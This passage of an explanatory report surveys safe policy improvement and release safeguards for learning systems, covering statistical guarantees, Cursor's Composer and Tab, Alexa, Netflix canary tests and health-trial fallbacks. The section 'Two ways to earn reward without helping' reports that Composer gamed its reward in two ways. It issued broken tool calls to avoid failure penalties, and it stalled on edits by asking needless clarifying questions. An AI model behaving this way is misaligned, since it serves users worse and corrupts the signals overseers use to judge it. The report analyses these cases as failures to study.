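Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They report that the method produced safe models with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness compared with earlier methods. "Safe" here means the average score from the learned harm model, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that model is. Comparisons also show only which of two answers is more harmful, as with the dueling bandits described earlier, so developers have to decide for themselves what level of harm is acceptable.

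### Changing only what the data support

A safety test accepts or rejects a whole policy. A candidate policy may be clearly better for most users but risky for a few, and the test does not let the operator release only the part that is clearly better.

In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) build caution into the policy. Their method, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in the log in each state. If an action's count in a state is below a threshold m, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to the action that looks best among those that meet the threshold.

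Suppose a tutoring system gives pupils at a certain level exercise A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time. The log contains hundreds of trials of A and B at that level but only three of C. With m = 20, the new policy keeps C at 20%, however good or bad those three results were, and gives the other 80% to the better of A and B.

Laroche and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy falls short of the baseline by no more than

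ζ = 4V / (1 − γ) × √(2 ln(2SA × 2^S / δ) / m) − (estimated improvement).

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions and V the largest possible total reward. The discount factor γ determines how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The estimated improvement is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in a model built from the log.

The theorem holds for logs of any size, but its bound is too loose to be of much use, so the practical case for SPIBB rests on its experiments. The paper's main test was a grid of 25 squares with four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a total reward of at most 1. With m = 20 and δ = 5%, the first term of ζ is about 128, so the theorem allows a loss more than 100 times the largest possible reward. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require an m of about 33 million.

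The evidence for SPIBB is fairly strong. Laroche and colleagues generated datasets and trained policies on them 100,000 times, then averaged the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary reinforcement learning quite often produced catastrophic policies, even from large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the log, and a lucky result could make such an action look excellent. With m = 20, SPIBB stayed safe and came close to the best possible policy on large datasets.

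On randomly generated problems with a very good baseline, only the SPIBB algorithms were safe in the worst 1% of runs. With a poor baseline, ordinary reinforcement learning was safe too and improved faster, because almost any change helped.

A variant lets the new policy reduce the probability of a rarely tried action but not increase it. In the tutoring example, the new policy could drop exercise C after three bad results. No theorem guarantees this variant's safety, but it was safer than the proven version in most of the experiments and usually performed better. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the sharp threshold with a limit on how much the policy can change, which is stricter where there is less data. This method was safer and performed better on average than SPIBB at m = 10.

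SPIBB also requires the baseline's exact probabilities, which operators don't always have. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds that hold when operators estimate them from the log. Like the original theorem, these bounds apply only to problems with a finite number of states. For a simulated helicopter with continuous positions and speeds, Laroche and colleagues had to replace the counts with a rough measure of similarity between states. Their neural-network version improved on the baseline and the standard method made it worse, but the safety theorem doesn't cover this case.

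Disagreement between good policies is a sign of doubt, as small counts are. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that can abstain for some people, leaving the decision to an expert or a safe default. The algorithm uses half of the data to find the treatment policy that appears to perform best, along with all the policies that perform almost as well. It makes each of these near-best policies abstain wherever it disagrees with the top one, then uses the other half of the data to choose among the modified policies.

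An abstention earns the average reward of the two treatments plus a small bonus p. With high probability, the shortfall from the best policy under consideration is at most of order 1/(pn), where n is the number of observations, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the complexity of the policies and the smallest propensity. Without the bonus, the bound is of order 1/√n. With 100 times as much data, the first bound shrinks by a factor of about 100 and the second by a factor of 10.

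The faster rate describes an actual benefit to patients only if doctors decide doubtful cases better than a coin toss by at least p. Otherwise, part of the bonus counted as reward in the theorem is not a real benefit. The theorem also compares the result with the best available policy rather than with the baseline, so it is not itself a safety guarantee. Sawarni and colleagues apply the algorithm to safe policy improvement separately.

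### Using the same data for both

Setting data aside is expensive when effects are small, and several methods try to use the whole log for both choosing and testing.

The simplest method is the Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA) from *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*. After each user, SEA uses the log to update a new policy. It then computes a lower confidence bound on the new policy's performance and an upper confidence bound on the performance of the policy in use, and switches to the new policy once the lower bound reaches the upper bound. After the switch, the new policy's random choices supply data on options the old policy rarely showed.

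This condition is demanding because both averages are uncertain. In the running example, the empirical Bernstein bound for the alternative would rise above a known 50% after about 12,000 visits, but the two intervals would not separate until about 16,000.

According to the theorem, the probability that SEA releases a worse policy at any given time is at most 2δ, which is 10% at δ = 5%. But SEA checks after every user, and the theorem doesn't limit the probability of a mistake over the whole run. The proof also uses bounds for policies chosen independently of the data, while SEA trains and tests its policy on the same log.

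None of this caused problems in the experiments, which included simulated searches on three datasets. When clicks were almost random, SEA never released a useful change. On two of the datasets, it therefore missed an improvement. An ordinary online learner raised ranking quality on those two by an average of 0.085 and 0.040, on a scale from 0 to 1, over ten million searches. On the third, the same learner lowered ranking quality by 0.014, and SEA avoided that loss.

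The experiments also included a version of SEA without confidence bounds, which resembles common industry practice and switches as soon as the new policy's estimate is higher. This version never did noticeably worse than the baseline either, and it usually released improvements sooner. The experiments therefore do not show that the bounds were needed, although a harder test might.

Most operators also have guardrail metrics, which an update must not worsen while it improves the main metric. If a candidate must pass a separate test on each guardrail, adding guardrails doesn't make a false release more likely, because a harmful candidate still has to pass the test on the guardrail it violates. But it does make good candidates more likely to fail. A candidate with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 59% chance of passing all five.

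The number of candidates is a bigger problem. In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) had 2,949 candidate policies for deciding which users of a consumer service should get text messages. The two guardrails were that user retention must not fall and that messaging costs must not rise by more than 50%. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the failure probability equally among all tests, would have to cover 5,898 combinations of policy and guardrail. At a total failure probability of 10%, each estimate would have to clear its limit by about 4.1 standard errors.

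SNPL first reduces the candidates to a shortlist, which in this case had at most ten policies. It scores each policy by its weakest guardrail result, adds random noise to the score and to the passing mark, and shortlists the policies that pass. The noise comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect a result. Because the shortlist barely depends on any single record, it can't closely fit chance patterns in the log, so SNPL can test the shortlisted policies on the same log after a modest correction. With ten policies and two guardrails, the required margin falls to about 2.6 standard errors. If no policy passes, SNPL keeps the baseline.

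Cho and colleagues ran 300 simulations by resampling about 13,000 real observations. With 12,000 observations, the exact version of SNPL released a policy in 99.3% of runs, compared with at most 34% for Bonferroni or data splitting. SNPL never released a policy that broke a guardrail.

A second version of SNPL uses doubly robust estimates and a normal approximation. It needed much less data, and at 1,000 observations it released a policy about 50% more often than its best competitor. But its guarantee is asymptotic, meaning the stated failure probability holds only in the limit of very large logs.

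With 500 observations or fewer, up to 44% of the policies released by one asymptotic data-splitting method broke a guardrail. The method kept only a quarter of the data, at most 125 observations, for the test. The 44% rate does not by itself show that the method exceeded its 10% limit, because the limit applies to all runs, including those that release nothing. If a method releases a policy in one run out of ten, nearly half of its releases could break a guardrail while the overall failure rate stays below 5%. An operator who takes δ to be the probability that a released update is harmful may therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

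SNPL is designed for weak signals and many candidates. On synthetic data with stronger signals and 2,500 candidates, it released a policy in only 20% of runs, compared with 54% for the Bonferroni correction, because its added noise hurt more than it helped.

In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine a decision that has become common with language models. A company that rents a model can't retrain it, but it can request N answers to each question and show the one that a scoring program rates highest. If the scoring program is imperfect, a larger N can favour worse answers that score well, so the company has to decide whether any N above 1 is an improvement.

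Its log contains one answer per question and a record of how good that answer was. Importance weighting seems impossible here, because the company doesn't know the probability with which the model produced each answer. Schweisthal and colleagues show that it doesn't need to. If F is the probability that a fresh answer to the same question would score lower, and exact repeats are negligible, the weight of the logged answer is

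w = N × F^(N − 1).

The company can estimate F by requesting more answers and scoring them. With N = 4, an answer that beats 90% of the others has a weight of about 2.9, and a median answer has a weight of 0.5. With N = 256, an answer at the 99th percentile has a weight of about 20, and a median answer has a weight of almost zero.

The paper's cautious selection rule computes lower confidence bounds on the improvement over N = 1 for all candidate values of N at once. It chooses the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero. The rule has what the paper calls a no-harm guarantee, but this guarantee is also only asymptotic.

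Schweisthal and colleagues tested the cautious rule on school mathematics problems. In the hardest case, a single answer was best, so any larger N would do harm. Choosing the N with the highest estimated value did harm in 77% of 100 runs with importance weighting and in 73% with the doubly robust estimator. The cautious rule reduced these rates to 1% and 14%. The 14% is well above the nominal 5%, probably because the log contains so little information about large N. At N = 256, the log's 3,973 questions had an effective sample size of about 25, and the doubly robust 95% intervals for this model contained the true value only 85% of the time.

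The cautious rule also gave smaller gains when a large N helped. With a better scoring program and a weaker model, always using N = 256 raised accuracy by 23.7 percentage points, while the cautious rule raised it by 16.2 with importance weighting and 20.6 with the doubly robust estimator.

The table shows which guarantees hold for a finite log and which are only asymptotic.

| Method | Status of the guarantee | Main condition or limitation |
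|---|---|---|
| High Confidence Policy Improvement with a concentration inequality | Holds for any amount of data | Known propensities, separate test data |
| The same with a t-test or bootstrap | Asymptotic | A log large enough for the approximation |
| Safety constraints for language models | Asymptotic with the t-test; a version with Hoeffding's bound holds for any amount of data | A harm model that measures the right thing |
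| SPIBB | Holds for any amount of data | A finite number of states; the permitted loss can exceed the largest possible reward |
| Safe Exploration Algorithm | Stated for any amount of data, but only at a single time | Bounds that remain valid when one log both trains and tests the policy |
| SNPL | One version for any amount of data, one asymptotic | A fixed list of candidates, known propensities |
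| Learning with abstention | Holds for finite data, up to a constant factor | Compares with the best policy, not with the baseline |
| Best-of-N selection | Asymptotic | Enough logged answers that resemble the ones a large N would select |

### One release after another

Operators rarely stop after one update, and repeated updates can produce better policies. In the Mountain Car experiments, a single update based on 200 episodes reached about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while repeated updates over the same number of episodes reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Running each improved policy produces data on better options, which makes the next improvement easier to find. But δ applies to only one release decision, so the chance of making at least one mistake can grow with each update.

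A service that tests an update every five hours, a pace the coding assistant Cursor has reached, runs 1,752 tests a year. At δ = 0.05, it should expect at most about 88 false passes, and that many only if every candidate is worse than the baseline and passes as often as the test allows. A team whose candidates are mostly good will have far fewer.

The probability of at least one false pass rises much faster. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally limited it to 2δ over any number of releases. Thomas (2017), *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected the limit to kδ for k tests, capped at 100%. At δ = 0.05, the corrected limit reaches 100% after 20 tests, or about four days at the five-hour pace. If these 20 tests were independent, the probability would be at most 64%. But successive candidates share training data, and Thomas notes that nobody has shown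 whether the lower limit still holds.

Repeated testing is more likely to let through many small losses than one large loss, as long as the normal approximation is good. With the 10,000 visits and that approximation from the running example, a policy that succeeds for 49% of users would pass about 2.5% of the time, while one that succeeds for only 40% would pass less than once in a million tests.

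Small losses can also add up across updates even when every test works perfectly. Many release rules tolerate a slight decline, since no one can prove from a finite log that one policy is exactly as good as another. Suppose a rule lets each update perform 1% worse than the previous release. After 50 updates, the service could retain only 0.99^50 ≈ 60.5% of its original performance. In the running example, the success rate could fall from 50% to about 30% in less than 11 days, at one update every five hours.

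The standard remedy for false passes is to divide δ among the tests. Keeping the probability of any false pass in a year below 5% allows each of the 1,752 tests a failure probability of about 0.003%. With a normal approximation, the required margin rises from 1.6 to 4.0 standard errors, so a candidate needs about six times as much data to pass with the same estimated improvement. The approximation is least reliable at such small probabilities, which is a reason to prefer exact bounds. If the number of tests is unknown, the operator can give each successive test a smaller share of δ, as SEGE does with its rounds.

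This is still needed with the confidence sequences described earlier. They let an operator check one policy as often as desired, but each new candidate is another chance to make a mistake.

The operator also needs fresh test data after each release. Suppose a policy passes its test partly by luck. Once released, it collects data that help produce the next candidate. The old test set has therefore influenced that candidate and can no longer serve as an independent check. Daedalus, the repeated version of the method in Thomas and colleagues' paper, avoids this problem by emptying its test set after each release. After a failed test, it keeps the data and adds to them.

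Emptying the test set after each release makes the tests less precise, because each test can use only the data collected since the last release. A service with 10,000 visits between releases must test each update on those visits alone, even if it has served millions of users. For their experiments, Thomas and colleagues used a variant that keeps all its test data, arguing that this adds little bias and makes the tests much more precise. The low error rates reported above come from this variant, which the proof covers only up to the first release.

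Neither remedy prevents permitted losses from compounding. A smaller tolerance would limit the total loss, but the number of users needed quickly becomes impractical. To keep the total loss over 50 releases within 1%, each release could lose only 0.02%. If an update and its predecessor both succeed 50% of the time, a direct comparison needs about 54,000 users on each policy to give the update an even chance of passing with a 1% tolerance. With a 0.02% tolerance, it needs about 135 million on each.

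A fixed baseline works much better. If every candidate has to come within 1% of the original policy, a release that passes correctly is never more than 1% below it, however many releases came before. Thomas and colleagues use an estimate of the initial policy's performance as their fixed minimum.

A fixed baseline doesn't protect later gains. If updates raise the success rate from 50% to 60%, a new release could lower it to 50% again and still pass. An operator can guard against this by raising the minimum after each improvement, which Thomas and colleagues allow, or by testing each candidate against both the original policy and the latest release.

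The comparison with the original policy also gets harder over time. If the population changes, a success rate measured last year no longer shows how that policy would perform today. After many updates, the logs may contain few of the choices the original policy would have made, so reweighting the logs gives only a rough estimate of its performance. The operator may have to keep using the original policy for a small share of users, who then miss any later improvements.

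## What safeguards do deployed learning systems use?

Few operators publicly explain how they decide whether to release an update. Cursor, whose five-hour pace appears above, is one of the more open ones. It makes a code editor with built-in AI models. One of them, Composer, carries out programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains Composer on users' responses.

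Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person directing the work is not, so Cursor learns from real users instead. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current version and collects billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from users' interactions with it.
2. It converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. It adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
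4. It runs the new version on its evaluation suites, including its own CursorBench, to check for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

This takes about five hours. The speed keeps the training data close to what the current version would produce, so Cursor needs little or none of the reweighting that older logs require.

In step 4, Cursor releases the new version unless it finds a regression, so weak evidence favours release, whereas under safe policy improvement it favours the old policy. Suppose a suite has 500 tasks, and the old version solves 60% of them on average and the new one 57%. If the two versions' results are independent, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the decline only about one time in four. The suites also consist of tasks, not people, so users first encounter a new version after the check.

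Cursor has measured users' responses in A/B tests of Composer 1.5. The model's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Changes this small take a lot of data to establish. If 10% of conversations had contained a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring the rate to about 9.7%, and a standard test would need roughly 144,000 conversations on each version to detect it reliably. Cursor may well have had that many, but Jackson and colleagues give no sample size or confidence level for these figures. They also give no bound on how much users may lose while the model learns.

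### Two ways to earn reward without helping

Composer learned two behaviors that increased its reward but made it worse for users. The first involved tool calls, the instructions it issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid a penalty for failing.

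Suppose Composer attempts 100 tasks, with a reward of 1 for each success and −1 for each failure. With 70 successes and 30 failures, its average reward is 0.40. If it issues broken calls on 20 of the tasks it would have failed, the log drops those 20 examples and the average rises to (70 − 10)/80 = 0.75, although no user is better off. More data or a stricter δ would not fix this, because the policy influences which outcomes enter the log. Either change would only raise the confidence with which a safety test on that log accepts the false improvement.

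Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they discovered it.

Cursor caught the second exploit through monitoring. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it did not write. Such questions are appropriate when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask them never reversed. The editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not changed the reward. That rate was an informal guardrail metric. The problem could have gone undetected in other metrics, because a larger share of a model's edits may well persist when it makes only easy ones.

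Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such exploits more likely but also easier to detect. The model can learn to exploit any part of the production system, but people who are trying to get work done will object to bad service, so each exploit amounts to a bug report. This is only partly reassuring, because the argument depends on a reward that captures what users want. In the case of the broken calls, Cursor was discarding the examples that would have shown the problem. Users also get worse help while they are exposing these exploits.

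Cursor first used this kind of training on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept with probability p, the expected reward of a suggestion is

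0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Tab therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Composer's reward had no such threshold between asking and editing.

Releasing a new version of Tab and collecting data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all the benefit came from showing users fewer unwanted suggestions. If users had initially accepted 30% of suggestions, for example, rejected suggestions would have fallen by about 30%.

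The account of Tab describes no safety test before release. Omitting one is easier to defend for Tab than for Composer, because a bad suggestion briefly distracts the user, while a bad edit can break a program.

### Limiting how much an update may change

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa has to decide which of thousands of "skills", or services, should handle each spoken request. A learner can improve these choices using measures of customer satisfaction, but an update may break requests that used to work. *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems* (Kachuee and Lee, 2022) therefore limits how far each new policy may depart from the current one.

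The replication rate measures how similar the current and new policies are. It is 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give each skill. If the current policy sends a request to skill A 90% of the time and skill B 10% of the time, and the new policy changes this to 80% and 20%, the replication rate is 1 − (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 90%.

Experts can set a different range for each type of request. In one configuration, the rate had to be at least 99% for shopping, home automation and notifications, between 90% and 97% for music, and between 80% and 95% for general knowledge. The upper limits force the new policy to try something different on some music and knowledge requests.

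A strict limit of this kind would bound users' losses, although Kachuee and Lee do not present it that way. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the new policy chooses differently on at most 1% of requests, its average immediate reward can be at most 0.01 lower. The operator can calculate this bound from the two policies' probabilities, without estimating rewards.

However, Kachuee and Lee enforce the limit through penalties during training, so the new policy can still violate it. They trained and tested their method on about 40 million logged requests. With a 99% minimum everywhere, it had 76% fewer violations than an unconstrained learner. The constraint lowered the estimated reward from 89.45% to 88.94%.

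They also tested the method on live traffic for a week, giving the new policy to about 3 million customers and using another 3 million as a control group. The new policy made the same choice as the control policy 99.11% of the time, meeting its 99% target, and raised the reward by a statistically significant 0.19%. The 99.11% is an average, so customers in some domains may have seen more change than the limit allowed. In a separate week, an older method with the same target matched the control policy only 98.13% of the time and produced no significant change in reward.

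A replication limit treats all changes alike. The permitted 1% could consist of harmless alternatives or the most damaging errors available, and only the reward distinguishes them. The limit is also measured against the current policy at each update, so permitted changes can accumulate across releases, as tolerated losses can.

### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged release, the operator gives a new version to a small share of users and extends it to the rest only if no problem appears. Software engineers call the first stage a canary test. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes how internet streaming companies do this. They give the new version to a tiny, randomly selected group, and if it performs worse, they halt the release and restore the previous version. Restoring the previous version is called a rollback,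 and software can do it automatically.

Unlike off-policy evaluation, a canary test exposes some users to a version that may be worse. But it measures their actual responses, and it works for changes that existing logs don't cover. It also doesn't require the old policy's propensities, because users are assigned to versions at random.

The number of people a bad release harms depends on how quickly the operator notices it. Developers at Netflix repeatedly checked statistical tests designed to be checked once, which led to false alarms. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes the sequential test that replaced them, which uses confidence sequences to allow repeated checks. It checks for changes in a metric's whole distribution, not only its average.

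One such metric is the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. Two versions can have the same average delay while one of them produces more very long waits. Those matter most, because people with slow connections are already closer to giving up on the service. The test therefore compares the two versions at every possible length of delay. With n observations of each version, the confidence band around each version's distribution extends above and below the observed curve by

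ε = 0.85 × √([ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(3224/δ)] / n).

The test raises an alarm when the new version's curve is worse than the old one's by more than 2ε at any point. It can also end in approval, once the data show that any worsening is smaller than a tolerance the developers chose. The probability of a wrong conclusion is at most δ.

In one canary test, a change to the Netflix application increased the median delay by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. At δ = 1%, the test detected this after about 65 seconds, and the release never reached the full population. In another test, a bug stopped videos from playing on several types of device, and the test detected it after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more in both cases.

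This is a formal guarantee in a live system, but it covers the test's conclusion and not the harm to users. The running example shows the difference. Suppose the default succeeds for 50% of users, the service gives a new version to as many users as the default, and the observed rates equal the true ones. With δ = 1%, the formula gives:

| New version's success rate | Users on the new version before the alarm | Successes lost among them |
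|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 140 | About 70 |
| 40% | About 3,600 | About 360 |
| 49% | About 369,000 | About 3,700 |

The smallest decline causes the most total loss before the alarm goes off, because halving a decline halves the loss per user but roughly quadruples the number of users needed to detect it. A test designed specifically for success rates would detect declines faster, but it would follow the same pattern.

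In practice, the third test would probably end much sooner because of the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the 49% version would pass after about 23,000 users, and the service would then release it to everyone. Lindon and colleagues report a strong concern that small regressions accumulate and substantially degrade the service.

The test for playback failures also assumes that the time between successful starts follows a stable distribution. That is reasonable for a test lasting seconds, but a test on a rarely used device may run long enough for viewing habits to change over the day. Lindon and colleagues are unsure how much this would weaken the guarantee, since the change affects both groups equally.

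Netflix was testing ordinary software, but an operator could use the same method to compare two versions of a learned policy. The main difficulty is that feedback may arrive more slowly. A failed video shows up within seconds, while Composer's users respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to work for hours before a user responds, in which case a canary group would have to stay small for much longer.

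Commercial tools for staged release are spreading. In September 2026 Cursor released Rollouts, which, according to Lalkaka's *Bots for the last mile*, follows a code change into production, flags regressions and acts to restore a healthy state. In November the monitoring company Datadog added a way to compare versions of an AI agent on live traffic (InfoQ, *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability*, 2026).

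### Fallback rules in health trials

A small health trial can't rely on an alarm that needs thousands of observations. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, a toothbrushing app for people at risk of dental disease. Its trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants, each enrolled for 70 days. Twice a day, an algorithm determined whether to send each participant a prompt. It used a form of Thompson sampling, pooled everyone's data and updated its policy every Sunday. Its reward was the quality of brushing, measured by an electric toothbrush, minus a penalty for prompts that might make later ones less effective.

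In *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) explain that the trial team set upper and lower thresholds for the number of prompts, because too many could annoy participants until they dropped out and too few would leave them without help. Staff checked the numbers every day. The team also kept the probability of a prompt away from 0 and 1. They did this for scientific reasons, but it also gave the log the coverage that off-policy evaluation needs.

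The team wrote three fallback rules in advance:

- If a participant's phone could not get a new schedule of prompts, it used the last one it had received. Each schedule covered 70 days.
- If the system could not construct a schedule from the policy, it decided each prompt by a coin toss.
- If data were missing or malformed, the system stored them but did not learn from them.

The trial needed all three safeguards. The learning service went down for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 participants, and for two days in January 2024, affecting 24. Their phones kept using the stored schedules. Separately, the system could not get one participant's app data for six days and left the affected records out of its updates.

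The same researchers worked on MiWaves, an app intended to reduce cannabis use among people aged 18 to 25. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) reports that MiWaves had 122 participants for 30 days each and updated its policy daily. If the policy failed to make a choice, the system picked between the two options with equal probability. If an update failed, the system kept the previous policy.

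Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, report problems in the MiWaves and Oralytics trials. On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the learning algorithm did not receive this information, so one participant got the option chosen for another. The developers fixed this within a day. Later, the software crashed twice because the server ran low on memory, and the team then added more memory and an automatic warning. In Oralytics, a timeout left some participants with blank schedules until the next business day. Staff found the fault when they noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled.

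Neither trial detected an unreasonable number of prompts or a probability outside the permitted range. The faults were in the software around the learner, which the theorems in the earlier sections do not cover because they assume that the chosen action reaches the right person. The fallback rules in these trials handle cases where it may not.

A coin toss is a reasonable fallback only because neither sending a prompt nor withholding one is likely to do much harm. Trella and colleagues note that when an action can have side effects, as with a drug, the participant's current condition should restrict the available actions.

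To check whether the Oralytics learner had learned anything real, Trella and colleagues simulated the trial 500 times for each of 16 situations, assuming that prompts made no difference in that situation. They compared the learner's actual estimates with the simulated ones. The learner's data gave good evidence that prompts helped in the evening for participants who had been brushing for only about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before, and that prompts did not help in the morning for engaged participants who already brushed for about 100 seconds. In a third situation, the estimated benefit had risen during the trial, but the simulations produced similar rises by chance, so an operator watching only the estimate could easily have mistaken the rise for learning.

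Everyone in the trial received the app, so these results do not show whether it made participants better off. The team planned a randomised controlled trial for the next phase.

### Formal guarantees in live systems

The operators limited quite different things, and most of the limits concern the system's own behaviour.

| System | What the operator limited | How it checked | Who bore the risk | What it measured |
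|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer | Regressions on evaluation tasks | Evaluation suites before release | Users of each new version | Persisting edits, dissatisfied follow-ups, latency |
| Tab | Unwanted suggestions, through the reward | No safety test described | Programmers who saw the suggestions | Number of suggestions, acceptance rate |
| Alexa | Departures from the current policy | Penalties in training, then a live A/B test | About 3 million customers in each test week | Satisfaction-based reward, replication rate |
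| Netflix | Longer delays and failed playback | A sequential test with failure probability δ | The canary group | Delay, successful starts |
| Oralytics | Number and probability of prompts | Daily checks by staff | 79 trial participants | Brushing quality |
| MiWaves | Number and probability of prompts | Automatic checks and alerts | 122 trial participants | Engagement with the app |

An operator can count prompts or compare two policies' probabilities exactly, before anyone is affected. Limits on users' outcomes are harder because they require estimates, and formal methods would be most useful there. Of these six systems, only Netflix reports a statistical guarantee for a test on users' outcomes. None reports a bound on users' total loss compared with a baseline.

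A limited search found no deployments from 2025 or 2026 that report a formal guarantee of safe exploration. A fuller search might find examples, and companies may use these methods without saying so publicly. The closest work was *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025), which deals with items that a recommender has never shown, such as new songs. Its method guarantees safety even without logged data on these items, but the guarantee limits how much the recommender can explore them. The paper therefore proposes relaxing the limit gradually, using the results of each release to decide how far to relax it in the next. It supports this with experiments rather than results from a live service.

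Other operators rely on human approval. *AutoLR* (2026) describes an industrial recommender for which AI agents propose and evaluate changes, while people control live A/B tests and full release. The agents completed 1,586 evaluations, and engineers selected the candidates for the nine launch reviews on record. The paper also identifies a fault in the automated part, the "KEEP ratchet", in which the system keeps a candidate that did well by luck as the baseline for later experiments. A series of such promotions can look like steady progress even though nobody can reproduce the gains.

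## Which false assumptions void the guarantees?

These formal guarantees depend on their assumptions. The failure probability δ accounts for unlucky data, but not for the chance that an assumption is false. An operator can detect some false assumptions, but others leave the computed bound looking sound, and more data then only makes the operator more confident in a wrong answer.

### Errors and gaps in the log

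Off-policy evaluation and safe policy improvement both need correct propensities, but the recorded ones can be wrong. Software may replace the policy's choice after logging it, perhaps because an item is out of stock. A fallback rule, like the coin toss in MiWaves, may also take over without updating the recorded propensity.

Suppose the service in the running example records a 5% chance of showing an alternative but shows it 6% of the time, and it succeeds for only 45% of users. In a log of 100,000 visits, the alternative appears 6,000 times and succeeds 2,700 times. Each success has a weight of 20, so the estimate is 0.54. The normal approximation gives a lower bound of about 0.52, so the alternative passes a test against the default's 50%. With only 10,000 visits, the lower bound would have been 0.49 and the alternative would have failed.

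This error is easy to catch because correct weights average about 1, and here they average 1.2. The self-normalised estimator divides by that average and returns the true 0.45. But neither the check nor the estimator helps if the errors cancel out across users. If the true chance is 6% for half of the users and 4% for the rest, the weights still average 1, and the estimate is biased whenever the two halves respond differently. Operators who have no recorded propensities sometimes estimate them from the log. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) warn in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* that this can bias a safety test and make violations more frequent.

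Missing outcomes cause a similar problem, which also affects learners that update on incomplete feedback. Suppose successes register at once, but a third of failures are still unrecorded when the test runs. An option that succeeds for 45% of users then appears to succeed for 55% of those with a known outcome. The operator can wait longer, which slows every release, or count each missing outcome as a failure for the candidate. The second remedy is safe but can reject good options. If 20% of outcomes go missing, whether successes or failures, an option with a 60% success rate would count as 48% and fail the test.

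### Causes that nobody recorded

A confounder is something that influences both which action a person receives and how things turn out. If the log omits it, reweighting can't correct for it. In this hypothetical clinic, doctors can see which patients are frail, but the records don't include it:

| Patients (half of each) | Share given the drug | Recover with the drug | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|---|
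| Robust | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| Frail | 30% | 35% | 40% |

If a drug lowers everyone's chance of recovery by 5 points but doctors give it mostly to healthier patients, the records can still show 63% of treated patients recovering and only 52% of untreated ones. Giving the drug to everyone would then pass a safety test based on these records. A million more records would only narrow the confidence interval around the false 11-point benefit.

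Kallus and Zhou (2018) stress in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* that nobody can verify the absence of confounding from the data, because no record contains the outcome the same person would have had under the other treatment. Their main example is hormone replacement therapy, which an observational study suggested reduced coronary heart disease by 40 to 50%. In a parallel randomised trial, researchers had to stop the treatment early because heart disease was dangerously more frequent among the women receiving it. One likely explanation for the discrepancy is that women who chose the therapy also tended to exercise and eat well.

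An online learner that makes its own random choices and records their probabilities largely avoids this problem. The problem returns when people can override or ignore the learner's choices, or when the operator starts from logs of human decisions.

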